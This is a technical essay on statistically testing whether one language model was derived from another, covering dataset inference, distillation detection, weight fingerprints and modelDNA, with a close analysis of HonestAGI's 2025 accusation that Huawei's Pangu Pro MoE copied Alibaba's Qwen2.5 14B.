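This formula is less damaging than it looks because it describes a fixed cut-off, whereas a t-test measures the gap against the noise in the scores. In the linear model, a t-test should keep the error rate near 5% if the private and public examples come from the same source. Szyller and colleagues also prove that, in more realistic networks, false positives arise however much private data the owner reveals. The experiment with the two halves of CIFAR10 is still the most direct evidence, because it used the actual procedure. Its result conflicts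 with the p-values of 0.675 and 1 for Maini and colleagues' independent models, so the test's reliability seems to depend on which independent model is tested.

Szyller and colleagues also found that thieves can evade the test with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small disturbances and so evens out its margins. The test missed a model trained this way on the stolen data, though the model's accuracy fell by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

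### Private data for language models

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) adapts the idea to language models, using 52 measurements of how well a model predicts each passage. Alice compares the suspect's behaviour on her training text with its behaviour on text she held back, which replaces the public pictures. She must set that text aside before she trains, and it must come from the same distribution as her training text and be unavailable to anyone else. She must also be able to see the suspect's prediction losses. Kuditipudi and colleagues explain that if Bob can get the held-back text, he can train on it too, and the difference that the test relies on disappears.

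Many authors have no held-back text, so *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) tried using some blogs as the held-back set for others. The blogs differed in subject and vocabulary, and even that small difference produced significant p-values for text the model had never trained on. The paper warns that an author could frame a company by choosing unusual held-back text.

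Its remedy is to generate matching text with another model, but *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that this fails on small collections. When the collection was the size of a typical benchmark, a classifier could separate the real text from the synthetic with an AUC above 0.78, and this difference hid any sign of memorisation. The test was right in only 12 of 32 cases, and it mostly erred by missing text that the models had trained on. The difference nearly vanished for a large sample of web text when the generator had trained on almost all of it (an AUC of 0.548, close to chance).

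Held-back text serves the same purpose here as control models in Nikolić and colleagues' test. It shows what result to expect when neither model derives from the other, and the test is unreliable when the held-back text is a poor match.

### Does a student carry its teacher's training order?

The training-run null, α ⊥ β, is false for students. If Alice had shuffled her data differently, her model would have given slightly different answers, and a student trained on them would have come out differently. The data-order test can therefore detect students in principle. The exact weight test can't, because relabelling the teacher's hidden units doesn't change its outputs.

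The effect may be too small to detect. In Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned models inherited, through their weights, a slight preference for text from late in Alice's run. A student would have to learn that preference from her model's outputs. This seems plausible if Bob trains the student on her model's full probabilities over text like her own training data. It seems much less likely if he trains it on answers to maths questions, which would do little to make it favour a web page from the end of Alice's run.

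The text-only version of the test may be more useful. If Alice obtained Bob's training set, for instance through a court, she could check whether her model wrote part of it. Her test would not depend on how much the student had learned from that text. But a positive result would show only that her model wrote the text, which Bob might have collected from public web pages.

### What a detector can compare a student with

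Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation invisible to methods that examine weights, and exclude it from their tool's verdicts. If the student had its own random start, the relabelling argument supports them, but only for tests that depend on how hidden units are numbered. The evidence has to come from behaviour, and every behavioural method needs an estimate of how the suspect would behave if it had never learned from the teacher.

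Output-agreement tests use control models to estimate how similar independently trained models should be. If Orrin's student agrees with Larkfield's model more than any control does, the tester rejects the null hypothesis that the student is no more similar to it than the controls are. But shared training data can produce the same result, as it did for the Pythia pair. Subliminal learning is little help in telling the two explanations apart, because hidden traits pass mainly between models with a common base.

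*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) makes a better comparison. It collects reference models that never trained on the disputed dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on that dataset. It then keeps the samples where fine-tuning clearly changes the responses, and checks whether the suspect model responds more like the original models or the fine-tuned copies. The method was designed for datasets, but Larkfield could use its own chatbot's answers as the dataset. It could then compare the explanation that Orrin's model trained on those answers with the explanation that it didn't, instead of only rejecting the second. The result would still depend on how well the reference models resembled Orrin's model before the disputed training.

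A provider can also plan ahead by watermarking its text, using a secret key to tilt the choice of words slightly. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that a model trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark. The key has the same role as the shuffled data order in the work of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Because the provider chose the key at random, shared training data shouldn't produce a match. In the work Zhu and colleagues cite, however, the learned watermark was not very robust to further fine-tuning, which most students receive.

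### The accusations of 2026

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

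To show that a model was trained on another model's outputs, a test has to reject the null hypothesis that it was not built from the other model. Weight tests on hidden units have little bearing on this claim, so a company that drew its own starting weights couldn't use a non-significant p-value from such a test to refute it.

Similar answers aren't enough to show that one model was trained on another's outputs, either. A Chinese model trained on a recent web crawl has learned from a great deal of text that American chatbots wrote, along with much of the same human writing that the American models trained on. The accusers therefore have to rule out a broader innocent explanation, that the model learned nothing from its American rivals beyond what it would have picked up from public text. The ideal control would be the same model retrained without the answers allegedly taken from those rivals,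 but only the accused company could make it.

A provider's records may be stronger evidence than any comparison of models. Logs of a group of accounts sending millions of systematic questions would be direct evidence about whether someone collected the answers on purpose, which a p-value cannot establish.

The Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard. That is an argument that distillation is acceptable. It doesn't dispute the null hypothesis, and even a perfect lineage test couldn't settle it. Whether distillation is acceptable here depends on the terms under which the American companies sold access to their models, and on whether those terms bind the company that trained the student.

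## Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5: judging an accusation against unrelated models

Unlike the distillation accusations of 2026, which concerned outputs, a dispute from the year before concerned weights. In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Statistics taken layer by layer from the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's, and much of the dispute was about that correlation.

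This reasoning tests the control-similarity null, the hypothesis that Pangu and Qwen2.5 are no more alike than other pairs of models. Its strength depends on whether those other pairs show how alike Pangu and Qwen2.5 would be if Huawei had trained its model from scratch.

### The accusation and the denial

Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), which means each block contains many alternative hidden layers, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen2.5 14B is an ordinary model with one hidden layer per block. A developer can turn an ordinary model into an MoE by copying its trained hidden layers to make the experts and then training further, a process called upcycling. HonestAGI's paper *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argues that Huawei made Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen2.5 14B this way. It also accuses Huawei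 of fabricating parts of its technical report, which describes training on 13 trillion tokens.

*Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Huawei published the model on 30 June and that the analysis appeared on GitHub on 4 July. The post also cited a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models".

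In Zhang Yushuo's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (2025), the lab acknowledges that some basic components included open-source code from other language models, and says it had marked the copyright and followed the licences. The Qwen notice fits that explanation. It is evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can copy the code that defines a network without copying any trained weights.

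Nobody involved was well placed to settle the question about the weights. Reuters could not contact HonestAGI or find out who was behind it, and Alibaba did not immediately comment. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis had been removed from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. The press reports mention no training logs or early checkpoints from Huawei that could have supported its denial. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir wrote that no neutral party had been able to rerun the analysis during the dispute.

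### What the correlation measures

HonestAGI's method needs only the two files of weights:

1. For each layer, take the attention table that produces queries (Q) and compute the standard deviation of its weights. Listing these values from the first layer to the last gives a curve.
2. Rescale the curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape matters.
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to the length of the other by filling in values along straight lines.
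4. Compute the correlation between the two models' curves.
5. Repeat for the key (K), value (V) and output (O) tables, and average the four results.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O.

The method reduces each table of millions of weights to one number, its standard deviation. Shuffling the table's rows doesn't change that number, so shuffling wouldn't hide copying. The method can also compare an MoE with an ordinary model, since both have attention tables. But two curves can have the same shape for reasons unrelated to copying. Suppose each curve is the sum of a trend that all models of this kind share and a part specific to that model. If the trend accounts for a share s of the variation between layers in both models, and the model-specific parts are unrelated, the expected correlation is about s. A correlation of 0.927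 could then mean that 93% of the variation follows a common trend.

An ordinary p-value for a correlation doesn't help here, because it comes from a test of whether the true correlation is zero. For two models with 48 layers each, the depth of Qwen2.5 14B, a correlation of 0.3 already has a p-value of about 0.04, and 0.7 has one of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The test would reject zero correlation for most of the pairs that HonestAGI regards as ordinary. Yoon and colleagues were therefore right to look at how other pairs score, but we still need to decide which pairs to use for the comparison.

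### A background that depends on the models in it

HonestAGI examined models from few sources. Of the 14 it lists, nine are Alibaba's, three are Llama models or derived from them, one is the Allen Institute's OLMoE, and one is Pangu. None are from Mistral, DeepSeek or 01.AI, whose designs closely follow Llama's.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, computed the same kind of statistic for a wider set, as a baseline for their own method. They compared 27 pairs of base models from different organisations, ten pairs of different-sized models from the same series, and 20 pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version. The table divides the 27 pairs by whether they include Gemma 7B or Falcon 7B, whose designs depart further from Llama's.

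| Pairs | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different organisations, including Gemma or Falcon | 13 | 0.48 to 0.77 |
| Different organisations, both from Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Yi, DeepSeek LLM and Qwen2.5 | 14 | 0.75 to 0.96 |
| Same series, different sizes | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 |
| Base model and its fine-tuned version | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Pangu's score of 0.927 is unremarkable against the 27 cross-organisation pairs. Five of them score higher, all among the 14 pairs of Llama-like models. The highest, at 0.956, is Llama 2 7B with DeepSeek LLM 7B. Ranking Pangu's score among all 27 pairs gives an approximate p-value of 6/28, or 0.21, and ranking it among the 14 gives 6/15, or 0.40.

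Chen and colleagues did not test Pangu, and their calculation may differ in detail from HonestAGI's. They report a correlation of 0.916 between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both models were in HonestAGI's collection, yet HonestAGI's paper describes correlations above 0.8 as rare even between closely related models. Running the same program on Pangu and all the other models would make the results directly comparable.

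A fair test also needs scores from models known to be derived from others. Pangu scores below all 20 fine-tuned models, but that doesn't clear Huawei, because HonestAGI alleges upcycling followed by trillions of tokens of training, which should change the weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. The closest case in HonestAGI's paper is Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by upcycling a model with 1.8 billion weights. HonestAGI plots the two models' curves and calls them strongly similar, but gives no correlation. Without typical scores for upcycled models that were then heavily trained, nobody can say whether Pangu's 0.927 is more likely under copying or under independent training.

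### Shared weights or a shared recipe

Another method separates the two better. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the Q and K tables themselves instead of their standard deviations. It first matches up the positions in the two models' embedding tables, using only tokens that both vocabularies contain, then measures the similarity of the attention tables in a way that ignores rotations and rescaling. Pangu and Qwen2.5 have different tokenisers, but the method can still compare them as long as their vocabularies overlap.

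Chen and colleagues ran this method too, and two of their same-series pairs show the difference:

| Pair | HonestAGI's statistic | AWM similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | 0.984 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 and Mixtral 8×7B | 0.986 | 0.667 |

Meta trained the two Llama models separately, and their tables have different shapes. A shared recipe and shared data gave them a correlation of 0.984 without shared weights. Mixtral, an MoE from the company that made Mistral 7B, has an AWM similarity of 0.667 to that model. The other nine same-series pairs have similarities of at most 0.084, which suggests that Mixtral was built using weights from some version of Mistral 7B. If so, the pair resembles what HonestAGI alleges about Pangu and Qwen2.5. HonestAGI's statistic cannot distinguish this pair from the two Llama models, but AWM can.

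Zeng and colleagues say that a comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. Huawei published Pangu's weights, so anyone can run the test. A similarity near 0.01 would be strong evidence for Huawei's account, and one near 0.7 would be hard to explain if Pangu was trained independently.

HonestAGI's paper also reports that the standard deviations of the hidden-layer tables follow closely matching curves in Pangu and Qwen2.5, which may be stronger evidence than the 0.927 score. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a match is rare among unrelated models. Their score, Trace, replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a table whose weights average about zero, these differ only by a constant factor, so the two scores should nearly agree on the attention tables. But Trace also covers the hidden layers, and it never exceeds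 0.62 on the 27 cross-organisation pairs. The score for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B falls from 0.956 to 0.36. The most likely reason is that unrelated models have similar attention curves but different hidden-layer curves, though differences between the two programs may also contribute.

HonestAGI plotted the hidden-layer curves but reported no correlation, and its only comparison was between two Qwen models, which did not match. Computing Trace for Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B would turn the plot into evidence that readers could weigh.

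### Innocent explanations and how to test them

Huawei never claimed that its model shared nothing with other models. Its developers used published code and may well have followed published advice on training. Unrelated models show how similar models are in general, but they are a poor guide to how similar two models with that much in common would be without copying. The table lists explanations other than copying and a comparison that would test each.

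| Innocent explanation | How it could raise the correlation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar architecture | The same layers do similar work at similar depths | Other organisations' models with the same design and number of layers |
| Copied initialisation code | The code may give each layer a particular spread of starting weights | The curves of untrained networks from both companies' code |
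| Similar training recipe | The optimiser, learning rate and weight decay affect how weights grow or shrink in each layer | Models trained with the same recipe on different data |
| Similar training data | Similar text may lead to similar development across layers | Models trained with different recipes on the same data |
| A trend common to all large models | Every curve rises and falls in roughly the same places | The same correlation after subtracting the average curve of many models |
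| Choice of the closest match | Among many candidates, one will look close by luck | A candidate named before the comparison, or a stricter cut-off |

The training recipe strongly affects this statistic. In experiments by Li and colleagues, HonestAGI's method, the Intrinsic Fingerprint, wrongly linked Qwen-style models trained from different seeds. Those models were small, and HonestAGI warns that its method is less reliable below a billion weights, but the Llama 2 pair shows the same effect at 7 and 13 billion.

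Training data may matter less for weight statistics than for outputs. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, describe a fingerprint made from the singular values and eigenvalues of products of the Q and K tables. These values stay the same when someone shuffles or rotates the weights. Among their ten unrelated models, Pythia 6.9B and Cerebras-GPT 1.3B both trained on the Pile, but the distance between them is 141.8, the third largest of the 45 distances. GPT-2 Large and Cerebras-GPT have similar designs but trained on different data, and they are only 43.4 apart, the second smallest distance. Wu and colleagues compared outputs and found more than twice the usual overlap between Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. These are only a few pairs, but they suggest that an accuser should worry first about shared design and recipe when comparing weight statistics, and about shared training data when comparing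 outputs.

Searching through many candidates makes a chance match more likely, so it also matters whether HonestAGI suspected Qwen2.5 14B before it began comparing models. The group does not report this in its paper.

### How modelDNA reports a match

Bin Adil and Aamir cite the Pangu dispute as one of three incidents that shaped modelDNA. They designed the tool on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. It shows each score beside those of unrelated pairs in its own database, which covers 37 base models. Its strongest verdict is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model.

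HonestAGI's correlation is only one of four signals. The others are:

- the similarity of the small lists of scaling factors and biases in each layer;
- the cosine similarity of the weights themselves, estimated from samples taken at the same positions in both models;
- the similarity of the largest singular values in a selection of layers.

A logistic model combines them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄))

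Here x₁ to x₄ are the four signals, and b₀ to b₄ are numbers fitted to pairs of models whose relationship is known. Bin Adil and Aamir don't allow a signal to have a negative weight, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If the tool can't compute a signal, for example because the tables have different shapes, it uses that signal's average for unrelated pairs, so a missing measurement never counts as a sign of copying.

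The tool reports a match only if p is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains, with a verdict described as "suggestive, not conclusive". That category would have been useful in July 2025, when the public had only an accusation and a denial to choose between.

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the logistic model to artificial pairs they generated, and advise readers to trust the ranking of candidates more than the exact probabilities. A calibrated probability also depends on how common derived pairs were in the fitting set. If half the pairs in that set were derived, but only one in 100 of the pairs a user checks is, a reported probability of 0.90 corresponds to a real probability of about 8%.

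### A benchmark with no errors

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose parentage the developers' documents confirm. They used 13 parent-and-child pairs and 107 pairs of models from different families. The tool identified the right parent for all 13 and matched none of the 107. The lowest probability it gave a true pair was 0.943, for Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, and the highest it gave a pair from different families was 0.660.

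They describe the abstention band as empty on this benchmark, but 0.660 lies inside it. The tool would have given no verdict on that pair, as intended. It would also have labelled the two models "same family, unresolved", although the benchmark puts them in different families.

If the 107 trials were independent, zero errors would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true false positive rate of up to 2.8%. They aren't independent, because all 13 children descend from the same eight base models, which form at most 28 pairs. With 28 independent trials, the limit would be about 10%. Even 2.8% would be too high for a public scanner, because an unrelated model compared with all 37 bases would get about one false match on average, though the tool skips bases with a different number of layers. Thirteen detections out of 13 are likewise compatible with a detection rate as low as 79%. Bin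 Adil and Aamir say that their result means "no errors at this scale" and that enlarging the benchmark is their first priority.

The 107 pairs also leave out the hardest cases, since the real benchmark has no twin runs and no category for models that share a recipe or a corpus. Independently trained models of the same shape do appear in the artificial test set, where the tool also made no false matches, and the reference database includes OpenLLaMA, which has Llama's shape but was trained separately. The real benchmark therefore shows that the tool rarely confuses one family with another, which was not the question in the Pangu dispute.

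### What recent tests count as independent

Other fingerprinting papers make similar choices. *AttnDiff*, which compares the patterns of attention inside models, is one that lists its unrelated models by name.

| Work | What it counts as independent | How hard the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| *AttnDiff* (2026) | Ten models compared with Llama 2 7B, five of them from the Qwen2.5 family | Easy: the ten represent only a few lineages, and all differ from Llama 2 in data |
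| Zhang and colleagues | Ten base models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights, from GPT-2 Large to Mistral 7B | Mostly easy: designs vary widely, though one pair shares a corpus |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 107 pairs from different families, built on eight bases | Moderate: some bases have similar designs |
| Zeng and colleagues | Eight models each for Llama 2 7B and 13B, and 90 pairs among 20 models | Moderate: the models include the first Llama and OpenLlama |
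| Chen and colleagues | 27 pairs from different organisations, with same-series pairs as a separate group | Harder: the second group shares recipes and data |
| Wu and colleagues | Pairs with no documented link, with models trained on the same corpus as a separate group | Hard on data, including models from other organisations |
| Li and colleagues | Models with the same recipe and data but different seeds | Hardest, but with very few pairs |

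Most of the easy comparisons clearly separate independent models from descendants. Zeng and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with eight independent models, whose similarities ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0081, and with eight descendants, the lowest of which scored 0.968. The first Llama had the highest score among the independent models, followed by OpenLlama at 0.0071. Similar designs may have raised these scores slightly, but the gap is too large for that to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues found much the same, with a highest value of 0.0084 across 27 pairs.

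Zhang and colleagues have a much thinner margin. They treat a distance below 24 as a match. In their main comparison, the nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away, and they report that related models stayed below 21. But in another experiment, a heavily pruned version of Llama 2 had a distance of 23.3, just inside the cut-off. They tested ten unrelated models and no twin runs, so we can't tell from their data how often an independently trained model with a similar recipe would fall below 24.

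Chen and colleagues' Trace score separates fine-tuned models from the rest without error, but its AUC falls to 0.85 on the harder task of telling same-series pairs from cross-organisation pairs. On that task, HonestAGI's statistic manages only 0.655 and AWM scores 0.256. AWM's low score is not a fault, because the method is meant to find inherited weights and nearly all the pairs in both groups have none in common.

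Wu and colleagues' measurements show how much a weak control can exaggerate the similarity between two models. The two Pythia models they followed through training ended with an overlap of 0.34, but the overlap with Qwen2.5 7B never rose above 0.10. An investigator who used only Qwen as a control would see the two Pythia models as extraordinarily alike. Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated the same mistake with output agreement.

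Negative pairs can also include related models, which are harder to tell apart. Bruckner reports 27,060 "impostor" trials for one-word answers, one for every ordered pair of different models among the 165 in the study. These include siblings and other relatives, because the trials test whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The method had an equal error rate of 7.3%, which means that at one cut-off it wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors and wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine matches. At that cut-off, it would wrongly accept nearly 2,000 impostor pairs, some of which may be close relatives that a lineage test should detect.

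### Accusers who choose the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also consider an accuser who acts in bad faith. They describe earlier work showing that an accuser can falsely claim that an independently trained model derives from their own by preparing special inputs to which both models respond alike. Their own experiments show the same problem in HuRef. This method looks inside the model but still runs chosen text through it, so an accuser who selects the text carefully can raise the similarity between two unrelated models.

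A test has a 5% false positive rate only if the tester chose the inputs without regard to how the suspect responds to them. Someone who tries 100 independent sets of inputs and reports only the best will get at least one false rejection 99.4% of the time. Readers could not detect this selection from the reported p-value.

A neutral examiner can prevent this by drawing the inputs at random once both models are fixed, and by running the same inputs on control models. Inputs that make all models look related will then make the controls look related too. The controls must resemble the suspect in design, or an accuser could search for inputs that only models of that design answer alike.

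Zhang and colleagues prefer to fingerprint a model's weights, which doesn't require running any inputs through it. They also tried to fake a match by altering Llama 2 7B so that its fingerprint would resemble Qwen2.5's. The altered model's predictions became useless, yet its fingerprint was still at a distance of about 6 from the original Llama fingerprint and 53 from Qwen2.5's. The result covers only the attacks they tried, but it suggests that this kind of fingerprint is hard to fake.

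HonestAGI's method uses only weights, not inputs, but its conclusion still depended on which models formed the background, which tables to average and how high a correlation to call suspicious. A reader can't tell from the paper whether the group made those choices before or after it saw Pangu's score. An accuser can remove that doubt by publishing the program, the control models and the cut-off before loading the suspect model's weights. Huawei could also have let an outside examiner compare its early checkpoints with Qwen2.5, since an upcycled model would have been closest to Qwen2.5 at the beginning of its training.
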